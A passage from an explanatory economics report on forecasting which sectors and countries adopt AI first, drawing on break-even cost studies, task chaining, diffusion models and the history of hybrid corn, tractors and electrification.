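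A forecaster can rank sectors by calculating the break-even firm size for each task and looking up what share of the workers who do it are in firms above that size. A high fixed cost delays automation in small firms, while a high cost of checking the AI's work delays it in firms of every size. For example, if checking a claim takes as long as assessing it, no insurer is large enough to break even by automating the assessment.

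### Computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied this kind of rule to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched O\*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system could take over, such as checking products for defects. In an online survey, they asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be. They estimated the five-year cost of training and maintaining a system that accurate, and compared it with what US firms of different sizes pay people for the same work.

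The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spots spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year. But the study estimates that engineering a typical system costs $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. The bakery would need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost alone, based on those figures and with benefits added to wages, as the study does elsewhere.

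Most firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of US pay outside farming, and automation would save firms money on only 23% of that. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Lower costs make surprisingly little extra work worth automating. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share of exposed pay worth automating rises from 23% to 49%. In the study's simulations, if costs halve every year from 2022, the share reaches half by 2026. If they fall by 10% a year, it is still below half in 2042. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise at a steady rate, because the remaining tasks are spread over smaller and smaller firms.

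If the cost of every system falls at the same rate, that rate affects when each task becomes profitable to automate but not which task becomes profitable first. A forecast of the order therefore doesn't need to estimate the rate.

The order can change if firms start to share systems. A vendor that sells one system to every bakery can spread the fixed cost over all of them. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that tasks accounting for 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating if one system per task could serve the whole economy. Sharing would most help the case for automating tasks scattered over thousands of small firms, which could then be automated before tasks concentrated in large ones. The researchers doubted this would happen quickly, since vendors have to win customers one at a time and firms are reluctant to share data.

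There is little evidence that this method predicts outcomes better than exposure alone. Svanberg and colleagues' measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between broad groups of occupations from 2010 to 2020, while an older score by Arntz and colleagues explained 10.7%. Matching the older score is respectable because their measures cover only vision and the older score covers many kinds of automation, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer one ranking to the other. The engineering costs also come from a single case study of a different kind of AI project.

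### What cheaper general models change

A firm that wants AI to draft letters or review contracts no longer has to build anything, because it can pay for a general model by subscription. F is then close to zero and the rule becomes

S > R + K

Because N is no longer in the calculation, AI can be profitable even for a business with one employee. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* describes small business owners who use ChatGPT to write copy, review contracts and do basic financial analysis. In its sample of more than 800,000 messages from US users, 16.8% of work-related messages were about tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. A small firm would never have hired anyone to do some of this work, so using AI for it may not replace much labor.

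Svanberg and colleagues partly foresaw this. They expected language models to transfer between settings better than vision models, but thought many uses would still need training on a firm's own data. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted AI to identify its proprietary parts from customers' photos, and no general model would have seen enough of those parts.

Firm size still matters for tasks that need AI connected to a firm's own systems, which are mostly the tasks that the 2023 exposure ratings put in the middle category. AI that writes software should make these connections cheaper, but it is unclear by how much. In the vision study, cutting engineering costs by 80% raised the share worth automating to no more than a third. A forecaster should therefore rank tasks that a chatbot can do alone first, in firms of every size, and rank the rest partly by how many people do them in one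 place.

Cheap models also make it more attractive to automate part of a task than all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the vision study by letting firms choose how accurate a system to buy. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but getting from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. Firms therefore often save most by using AI for the easier part and paying people to do the rest. With this choice, individual firms could profitably save about 11% of exposed pay, mostly through partial automation. The earlier 23% came from a different model, so the lower figure doesn't mean AI has become less attractive.

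Li and colleagues expect many tasks to stay partly automated permanently. If they are right, the order in which firms start using AI for tasks could differ a lot from the order in which they stop using people for them. For example, if a task requires 99.9% accuracy but AI can cheaply reach only 95%, firms could start using AI for it early and never stop using people.

### Pay, productivity and adoption

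Even two people with the same job in the same firm can differ in how much AI would save. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, argue that AI's ability matters only relative to the worker it would replace. In its simplest form, the comparison is between two costs per unit of work:

cost of using AI ÷ AI's productivity < wage ÷ worker's productivity

Suppose AI costs $30 an hour, including the time someone spends supervising it, and translates five pages in that hour, or $6 a page. A translator who earns $40 an hour and finishes four pages costs $10 a page, so AI is cheaper. A faster translator on the same wage who finishes eight pages costs $5 a page and keeps the work. Exposure is identical in the two cases. (These numbers are invented too.)

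Lindenlaub and colleagues used a representative survey of German employees about whether they use AI, linked to data on the workers and their workplaces. They estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay, and took AI's productivity from existing exposure scores. Nobody records what it costs to use AI for each task, so they inferred the cost from adoption. If workers rarely use AI for a task where it should be productive, the cost of using it must be high.

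The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. That 14% is close to the 13% that the best exposure score explained in Adhikari's comparison with Claude use. By the same rough conversion as before, exposure would put about 62% of pairs of occupations in the right order, and the new index about 78%. The two approaches differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

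However, much of the improvement may be circular, because the researchers inferred the index's user costs from adoption and then judged the index by how well it accounts for adoption. If every occupation had its own cost, such an index could fit perfectly without predicting anything. The actual costs belong to tasks, and many occupations share similar tasks, so the index is more constrained and its fit is some evidence for the method. But 60% is probably an upper limit on how well the method would do on occupations or years that weren't used to estimate the costs. A fair test would estimate the costs from half of the occupations and use them to rank the other half, or estimate them from one year's survey and predict which occupations adopt AI next. Until such a test is done, the 14% is more useful to a forecaster, because it shows how much of the variation in adoption is left unexplained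 by exposure.

### Steps that go together

The break-even rule treats each task separately, but work often passes from one step to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the last. A chain saves the time spent checking the earlier steps, but it succeeds only if AI gets every step right.

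The times and probabilities below come from their example. The job, an analyst's monthly report, is made up to go with them.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures from branches | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Explaining the unusual ones | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Writing the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The analyst repeats a failed attempt until it works, so the expected time with AI is the checking time divided by the chance of success. If each step is considered separately, only the summary is worth giving to AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 minutes. The analyst does the other two steps by hand, and the whole report takes 35.4 minutes.

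If AI does all three steps and the analyst checks only the summary, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. Each attempt takes four minutes to check, so the expected time is 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. The analyst gives AI the middle step even though it fails 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would break the chain of AI steps.

By contrast, a person would still do an isolated step that takes eight minutes by hand and six minutes to check, and at which AI succeeds 70% of the time, because using AI would take 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average. AI has therefore taken over a step it usually gets wrong before one it usually gets right. If two of these easier steps were next to each other, chaining them would take 6 ÷ 0.7² = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and both would be automated at the same time.

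The model's weak point is the assumption that checking the last step is enough. An analyst who reads only a plausible summary may not notice that it rests on a wrong explanation. The model works best where mistakes show up in the final product, as when a program fails its tests. If mistakes stay hidden, a careful firm will check the steps in between, which shrinks the advantage of the chain.

There is some evidence of chaining in practice. In an early version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues combined records of Claude use with O\*NET tasks and had GPT-5-mini put the tasks in the order a worker would do them. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was. The difference fell to between four and six points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. After those adjustments, tasks two places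 away made almost no difference. The average chain was only 1.45 tasks long.

A language model asked to order tasks may put similar ones side by side, and similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well, so some of the effect could appear without any chaining. The October version of the paper partly answers this objection, because it finds the same pattern in business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order. Chaining therefore looks real but small so far. Forecasters should expect it to matter more as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains, and should then rank whole stretches of work instead of single steps.

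### What developers choose to work on

AI companies also need to break even. Improving a model at some kind of work is a fixed cost, and the possible return depends on how much all employers together spend on that work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses this reasoning in an Epoch researcher's February forecast about three of his own tasks.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. Claude Code produced a working site, but the site's predictions were badly wrong. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. The second task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. ChatGPT's browsing agent transferred the text but made up the footnotes, and he gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding by mid-2028. The third task was to write an article from data he supplied.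 After making about 40 comments on Claude's drafts, he still preferred to start again, and he gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding by around the end of 2028.

So he expected AI to automate coding before writing, although he found writing the article easier than building the website. One reason was money. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a total roughly nine times as large for software as for writing. The other reason was that good writing is hard to check.

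AI has since improved at coding faster than he assumed. He thought the website would take a person several days, and expected AI to manage software tasks of about one day by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra can already finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, so AI can probably build the website now, a year ahead of his 50% date. If AI's time horizon for operating a computer through its screen is still 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, as it was in early 2025, it is now between 24 minutes and an hour. Copying the article takes him two hours, so AI should still be unable to do it. This fits his order, but it is an extrapolation, not a rerun of his test. There is no comparable measure of progress on articles, and his 50% dates for the last two tasks were only about six months apart, so either order was almost equally likely.

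Software is both lucrative and easy to check, so the forecast can't separate the effects of money and checkability. Legal writing is a better test because it pays well but is hard to check, and AI has done worse at it than at other text work. This suggests that checkability matters more, though one field is limited evidence.

### Why automated tasks need not mean lost jobs

AI can spread through an occupation without reducing employment, as in radiology. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) assesses 921 US occupations on three questions: whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person remains central to the work, and whether demand will grow enough to absorb the productivity gain.

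Court reporters and data entry clerks are both highly exposed, but they differ on the second question because the law in most of the US requires a person to certify the court record. The answer to the third question depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI reduces the labor needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. If customers then buy 15% more, employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). If they buy only 4% more, employment falls by about 6%.

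*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026, full report) sorts the occupations into four groups. Data entry clerks are typical of the first group, lawyers of the second, tutors of the third and plumbers of the fourth.

| Group | Share of jobs | Working time on tasks AI could speed up | Working time on such tasks, counted by actual ChatGPT use | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
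|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67% | 15% | 0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | 0.6 points |

The groups depend on rough inputs. Richmond had GPT-5.4 judge how necessary people are and how much demand would respond to a lower price. The results put software developers among the occupations where demand would grow most, but OpenAI's announcement lists them with the jobs that will reorganize, a group where Richmond says employment may fall. OpenAI also sells the technology, so it has an interest in a forecast that puts only 18% of jobs at high risk.

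Still, the table shows why adoption is a poor guide to job losses. People use ChatGPT almost as much for the work of occupations that OpenAI expects to grow as for the work of those at highest risk. Unemployment doesn't follow the expected order either, having risen most in the group where OpenAI expects the least change. OpenAI stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses, and the unemployment figures so far don't support using them that way.

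## Diffusion models and the order of past rollouts

AI is too new for anyone to know which sectors will finish adopting it first. We have complete records for older technologies such as hybrid corn, tractors and electric motors, so we can ask how much of each one's order of adoption a forecaster could have predicted.

### S-curves and the Bass model

A graph of the share of people or firms using a new technology usually has the shape of a stretched S. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until roughly half of the eventual users have joined, and slows down again because few are left. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

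P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling that this share approaches, b sets how fast the share approaches K, and a shifts the curve earlier or later.

The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer products, gives a reason for the shape. Some people adopt on their own initiative, and p is the rate at which they do so. Others imitate people who have already adopted, and q measures how strongly. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

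dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The first bracket is the yearly rate at which people who haven't adopted yet do so, and the second is the share of people who haven't adopted yet. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. As F grows, imitation accounts for more of the adoption rate.

The right-hand side is largest when F = (q − p) ÷ 2q. Adoption reaches that point, its busiest moment, at

t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

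years after launch. With q = 0.38 and p = 0.03, this is 2.54 ÷ 0.41, or about 6.2 years. With the same q and p = 0.01, it is 3.64 ÷ 0.39, or about 9.3 years. People in the second case imitate one another just as readily, but there are fewer early users to imitate.

The table adds a third sector, where few adopt independently but imitation is strong. All the values of p and q are invented.

| Sector | p | q | Years to 10% of adopters | Years to the peak | Years to 50% of adopters |
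|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

This order follows entirely from numbers that the forecaster had to supply. The years are counted from each sector's launch, which the model can't predict. If a regulator delays the launch in sector A by four years, A peaks after B. Even if the sectors launch together, the order depends on the threshold, since A reaches 10% before C but C reaches 50% more than a year before A.

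A forecaster can estimate p and q from a sector's early adoption figures, but those figures contain little information about where adoption will level off. Suppose two sectors both start at 1% and follow logistic curves with b = 0.7, one toward a ceiling of 90% and the other toward 30%. After three years they are at 7.6% and 6.6%, a gap that an ordinary survey could easily miss. After ten years they are at 83% and 29%. By the time a forecaster can distinguish the two sectors from the data, much of the order is visible without a model.

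Researchers have rarely applied such models to AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) found only a few quantitative studies, including one that applied the Bass model to AI patents. That study found that different kinds of AI follow different life cycles, depending heavily on the incentives in each field, so one sector's p and q may be a poor guide to another's. A diffusion model can predict an order only if the forecaster can infer the launch date, p or q from something observable about each sector beforehand.

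### Why hybrid corn reached Iowa before Alabama

The classic search for such observable features is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), an economics dissertation about a new kind of seed. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than older varieties. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and in 132 smaller districts within them. Each curve summarized a place's history in three numbers: when hybrids took off, how fast they spread and the share at which they leveled off.

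According to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021), the curves explain more than 90% of the variation in every case. But Griliches adjusted each curve's ceiling, K, until the finished data formed a straight line on special graph paper. He also dropped observations close to zero or the ceiling. The good fit shows that the S-curve summarizes a completed rollout well, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted the rollout from its first years.

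The differences between places are more useful to a forecaster. Griliches dated take-off to the year when hybrids reached 10% of a district's corn acreage. Parts of Iowa and Illinois reached that level in 1935 or 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South was later mainly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. The 10% date has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in local tests, so districts took off largely in the order in which good seed became available.

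Seed producers went first to the places where they expected the most profit. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, measured market size by density, meaning corn acreage as a share of farmland. Denser areas got hybrids earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. By the same rough conversion as for exposure scores, density alone would put about 75% of pairs of districts in the right order, and about 86% without the Southeast. The exposure scores put 67 to 73% of pairs in the right order when Adhikari compared them with Claude use. The corn figures may be a little high, since the accompanying chart shows average density for each year of entry, which hides exceptions.

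The second variable was the cost of entering a new area. A hybrid bred for one district was a good starting point for the next, so Griliches estimated this cost from the earliest date when producers had entered any neighboring district. Hybrids also spread faster east and west than north and south, because the length of the growing season depends on latitude. The two variables together explained much of the variation in when hybrids arrived.

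A forecaster in 1930 could have known some of this. Griliches took his figures on acreage and machinery from 1949 and 1950, after most of the rollout, and the success of hybrids may have led some farmers to plant more corn. Still, the Corn Belt was in roughly the same place in 1930, so older figures would probably have given a similar ranking. The neighbors' dates become known only as the rollout proceeds, so they can help predict which district comes next, but not the whole order in advance.

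The Southeast is a clearer case of explanation in hindsight. Griliches attributes its delay to the region's agricultural experiment stations, which started their research late, and to obstacles private seed companies faced there. The stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and did more than the importance of corn in their states would suggest. A careful forecaster could have looked up what each station was working on, but would first have had to guess that this work mattered so much. A forecast based on market size should therefore score 0.7, and the improvement to 0.9 comes from hindsight.

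Griliches was less successful at explaining changes over time. He tried to explain each year's increase in hybrid planting using the price of corn, the price of seed and how well hybrids had recently performed. The upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing significant. Someone who knew the economics of corn could say a good deal about which places would adopt hybrids first, but very little about how much hybrid planting would grow in a given year.

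However, the best-known forecast of hybrid corn gave a date, and it was right. In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farm magazine about a coming revolution in corn breeding: "I am certain that it will come within 10 or 15 years." Hybrids covered 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Wallace was unusually well placed to predict this, since the following year he founded the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed. We also can't tell from one success how many confident forecasts of other farm revolutions failed.

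### Leading at the start and at the finish

The places that reached 10% adoption of hybrid corn first also tended to lead at 50% and 90%, unlike sectors A and C in the table. AI may not follow this pattern. The order tended to hold for corn because hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so districts with high yields gained the most bushels per acre. Farmers there switched faster, and nearly all of them switched eventually. In the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, hybrids leveled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage.

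Profit predicted the order in which regions adopted much better than it would have predicted the order among individual farmers. Sociologists who studied which farmers adopted first had pointed to personality, education and social standing. Griliches tested similar measures, such as standards of living, and found that they didn't help explain the differences between states. He suspected that personal differences average out over a large area. He also admitted that the economic and sociological explanations are hard to separate, because poor farmers and poor corn land were usually found together. This suggests that a forecaster who can rank sectors by the profit from adopting AI may still be unable to predict which firm in a sector will adopt it first.

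Profitability seemed to explain adoption even better for industrial equipment, where Edwin Mansfield applied a similar method in 1961. According to Stokey, Mansfield's data covered twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Mansfield explained the speed of adoption by how quickly the investment paid for itself and how large it was relative to a firm's assets. The correlation between the speeds given by his equation and the actual speeds was 0.997.

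This is much less impressive than it looks, because Mansfield fitted twelve observations with six adjustable numbers: a constant for each of the four industries and a coefficient for each of the two economic variables. He also relied on firms' reported payback periods, which a forecaster would have had to estimate well before most firms had bought the equipment. The industry constants do less harm to a forecast of order, because two innovations in the same industry share a constant, which cancels when we compare them. But even a perfect ranking by speed doesn't show which innovation arrives first, since each has its own launch date.

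### Tractors reversed the order

Regions adopted different farm technologies in different orders. According to *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (2024), an article from the think tank AEI, tractors spread first in the Wheat Belt of Kansas and the Dakotas during the 1920s, then in the Corn Belt states of Iowa, Illinois and Nebraska between 1930 and 1940. A forecaster who used that order to predict the spread of hybrid corn would have wrongly put Kansas ahead of Iowa.

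The usual explanation for the order in which farms adopted tractors is technical. Wheat growers mainly needed to pull plows and harvesting machines. Corn growers also had to weed between rows of growing plants, which the first tractors did badly. Anyone who compared the tasks on each kind of farm with what a tractor could do in 1920 would probably have got the order right. This is the same method as ranking tasks by technical feasibility, and it needed no hindsight.

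The timing was much harder to foresee. Stokey reports that the price of tractors, adjusted for quality, fell most steeply before 1920, when few farmers were buying them. Wages then stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s and rose sharply until the end of the Second World War. In the model Stokey describes, expensive labor made tractors profitable because they needed less labor than horses. The model fits the history well, but using it to forecast the dates of the rollout would have required knowing the wages of the 1930s and 1940s in advance. Wheat and corn farmers both faced rising wages, so wages mostly affected how fast both groups adopted tractors and mattered less for which group adopted them first.

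### Telephone exchanges and factory floors

Automatic telephone switchboards also spread in a sensible order, but much later than almost anyone would have expected. AEI's article recounts that they were at first profitable only in larger markets. They spread to smaller ones as the equipment improved or the areas served by an exchange grew, as the break-even rule would predict. But inventors had produced automatic switchboards in the 1880s, and there were still some 180,000 telephone operators in the 1930s. The last hand-operated switchboard in the United States closed in 1991. The telephone company AT&T had to reorganize the rest of its business before it could replace operators, because their work was tied into nearly everything else it did.

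Factory owners had a similar problem with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor kept this layout and saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and placing the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

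Printers and clothing makers were among the early users of electric power because they valued clean, steady power even in an old building. After that, because layout mattered, industries growing fast enough to build new factories tended to adopt it before those with sound old ones. The economic historian Paul David, whose work AEI summarizes, found that electrification gained momentum in the US only after 1914 to 1917, when changes in regulation let entrepreneurs experiment with new methods of production.

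A forecaster in 1900 trying to predict which industries would electrify first could have had the right data and still ranked them by the wrong feature. The growth of each industry and the age of its factories were observable. But the natural comparison at the time was between the cost of steam power and the cost of electric power, which leaves out the layout of the factory. Economists worked out the importance of layout mostly in hindsight.

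The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If reorganizing a whole process saves the most, new firms and fast-growing sectors could overtake sectors where AI already does more of the individual tasks. Exposure scores may not predict this, because none of them includes the age of a firm's procedures.

### What the technology is for

General purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and the internet, are useful in many sectors and prompt further inventions there. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that economics offers little insight into when the next one will arrive, but some insight into who will adopt it, and why, once it has arrived. This supports forecasting order rather than dates, but only once the technology exists.

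Research on these technologies has focused on the cost of adapting to them. Before a business benefits, it has to develop new processes, products or skills, and economists call this work co-invention. Large firms and firms in big cities find it easier because they have more money and more experts nearby. If co-invention were all that mattered, the same kinds of businesses would always adopt new technologies first.

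Agrawal and colleagues add that each technology's particular benefit also affects the order. Steam supplied power, so it should have been worth most to businesses that needed a lot of power and lacked a good river. The internet made communication cheap, so it should have been worth most to isolated businesses.

A study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000 provides some evidence on how businesses adopted the internet. Establishments in large cities were more likely than those in smaller places to have adopted advanced tools, such as software for planning a firm's resources or managing its customers, but somewhat less likely to have adopted email and web browsing. The pattern was clearest when a tool's difficulty and its benefit favored the same kind of place. Rural areas led on simple tools for communicating with the outside world, and cities led on complicated tools for use inside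 a business. Neither had a consistent lead on complicated tools that connected different businesses.

So the rule "big cities first" would have been right about one part of the internet and wrong about another. A forecaster in 1995 could have worked this out by asking who gains most from cheap communication. But the 2005 study emphasized the cities' lead, and two later papers by the same researchers looked only at advanced tools. Agrawal and colleagues gave the rural result equal weight much later, after the outcome was known. Their account is plausible, but they haven't used it to predict an order that was still unknown.

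The first organizations to adopt a technology also aren't necessarily the first to benefit from it. Agrawal and colleagues cite research finding that hospitals with few health IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adopting electronic medical records. Ranking hospitals by adoption date would have put some of these ahead of hospitals that waited and avoided those costs.

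### Do the same countries lead each time?

The largest body of evidence on past rollouts compares countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. The lag averaged 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn 2010), with a standard deviation of 39 years. Usable records of the first ship or telephone are rare, so they inferred adoption dates from how the growth of use slowed over time in each country. They estimated that the US adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

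Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance in these lags, differences between countries for 18%, and the overlap between the two for 11%. The other 17% was unexplained. The 18% understates how much country differences matter when ordering countries on a single technology, because the technology's effect is the same for every country and cancels, like the common pace C. Leaving the overlap aside, the remaining variance is split about evenly between a country's usual lead or lag and factors specific to that country and technology.

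This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between a country's positions on any two technologies. By the usual rough conversion, copying the order of countries from one technology to another would get about two-thirds of pairs right. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries. Country differences accounted for 14% of the variance and 28% was unexplained, which implies a lower correlation of about 0.3, with roughly 60% of pairs right.

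Past technologies are a good guide to which countries will use a new one most, but a poor guide to where its use will grow fastest. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that rankings of countries by level of adoption are very similar across technologies. *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg, 2013) found a correlation of only about 0.2 between rankings by speed of adoption, enough to order about 57% of pairs of countries correctly. Both results can be right, because rich countries tend to use more of nearly everything, while a poorer country that starts late can still catch up quickly.

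*World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, supports the first half of this. It calculates how many years earlier the US had used each of ten technologies as intensively as another country does now. Countries far behind on one technology tended to be far behind on the others and on income per person. A forecaster could have used a list of incomes to predict much of the order in which countries took up these technologies.

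Such a list works until countries' income rankings change. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan was about as slow as Latin America to adopt steam and motor ships, but adopted several twentieth-century technologies faster than the average rich country. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies more slowly than sub-Saharan Africa, and almost always more slowly than Latin America. They adopted later technologies about as fast as the rich countries, while Latin America fell behind the world average. In 1950, a forecaster who relied on the record would have expected Argentina to adopt computers and mobile phones before South Korea. Economists can now connect the reversal to East Asia's rapid growth, but the forecaster would have had to predict that growth to get the order right.

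Broad groups of countries were much easier to put in order. Fink and colleagues found that advanced economies typically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the world average, and that African countries adopted most of them from 10 to more than 50 years after it.

Even the broad order is becoming less useful to know, however, because the gaps between countries are shrinking. In Comin and Hobijn's data, countries adopted a technology about 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. Ships and railroads took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Sub-Saharan Africa was 22 years behind the average country on passenger aviation, but only one or two years behind on the most recent technologies.

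First use and heavy use can also follow different patterns. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones on average. Their figure for 4G mobile networks is 135%, but it measures how many people live within reach of a network, not how much they use it.

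Forecasters can also use geography, which is known in advance. Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg found that countries far from the leading adopters take up technologies more slowly, even after adjusting for income. The effect fades as a technology spreads, so distance should be most useful for ordering the early adopters. As with Griliches's similar finding about neighboring districts, the forecaster must already know who the leaders are.

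### How AI differs from corn and tractors

The most important difference for forecasting order is when the technology becomes available to each group. Alabama got hybrid corn late mainly because no one had bred a good hybrid for Alabama, but a new chatbot becomes available to accountants, teachers and farmers on the same day, through phones and computers they already own. Availability explained most of the order for corn. Without it, a forecast has to rely on differences in adoption speed and ceilings, which are harder to predict.

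The contrast is weaker for AI that has to work inside a firm's own systems. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders still had to produce a suitable seed for each place. Similarly, someone has to adapt a general model to medical records or insurance claims before a hospital or an insurer can use it. Vendors will presumably start where the market is large and their existing products need little adaptation.

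A forecaster could therefore try Griliches's two variables on AI by measuring how much a sector spends on the work in question and how closely it resembles a sector that vendors already serve. Both are observable now. Nobody has yet shown that they predict the order of AI adoption, and the history of hybrid corn suggests that they would miss some cases like the Southeast, where local institutions caused delays.

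AI also improves much faster during its rollout than most earlier technologies did. The Bass model assumes a fixed pool of eventual adopters, which was nearly true for hybrid corn. Griliches noted that better hybrids could raise the ceiling on adoption, but a constant ceiling fit the data almost everywhere. With AI, adoption in a sector could level off at 30% because current models make too many mistakes, then rise again when a better model comes out. The sector's early adoption curve would then be a poor guide to its final place in the order.

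Roman and Bertolotti allow for this by letting the ceiling of each technology rise as related technologies develop. In their model, too much investment can then produce booms and busts instead of a smooth S-curve. But for simplicity they give every technology the same rates of growth and diffusion, so the model has no differences between sectors that could be used to derive an order.

AI has spread unusually fast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that people have adopted it faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million used leading systems every week by early 2026. The web opened to the public in 1991 and took more than a decade to reach that many users. Roman and Bertolotti cite a study of one US university where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical diffusion benchmarks. But the old order of countries is still visible,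 since probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

These comparisons somewhat overstate how quickly AI spread relative to earlier technologies. People had to buy an expensive new machine to adopt the personal computer, and they needed computers and connections to use the web, whereas AI could use all of these from the start. The measured speed also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype from 1973, which gives it an average adoption lag of 37 years, although electric cars were on the road before 1900. Similarly, AI's rollout looks much faster when dated from ChatGPT in 2022 than from the first language models. The choice matters less when comparing sectors, because the same starting date applies to all of them.

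Weekly use of a chatbot is also an early stage of adoption. When Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid corn, almost none planted all their acreage with it, and most planted only a small part. A survey like Henseke's, which counts any use, would have counted a trial plot the same as a complete switch. Such surveys can show which sectors started using AI first, but not which have handed over the most work to it.

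## How law and place change the order

A firm may not be free to use an AI system even when it works and would save it money. *Friction* here means whatever delays adoption once AI is feasible and profitable. It changes the order of automation as well as the dates because some kinds of work face much more of it than others. A programmer can start using AI without asking anyone, while a hospital may need a regulator, an insurer and its own doctors to agree. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as one likely reason why software development is the most common use of Claude across all countries.

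### Who has to agree

The common kinds of friction end in different ways, which matters for a forecast.

- A regulator may have to approve the system first. The delay is the time it takes to run a trial and review the results, and past approvals give some idea of how long that is.
- The law may reserve an act, such as signing an audit report, for a licensed person. Better AI doesn't remove this obstacle. Only a change in the law does.
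- Someone has to pay for mistakes. If insurers won't cover a system that works alone, as often happens with software that reads scans, firms will keep a person in charge even where the law doesn't require one.
- A union or profession may control how the work is done. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated terminals until September 2030. Rotterdam opened a largely automated one in 1993.
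- Privacy law may restrict the data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data protection regulator objected to how it handled personal information.

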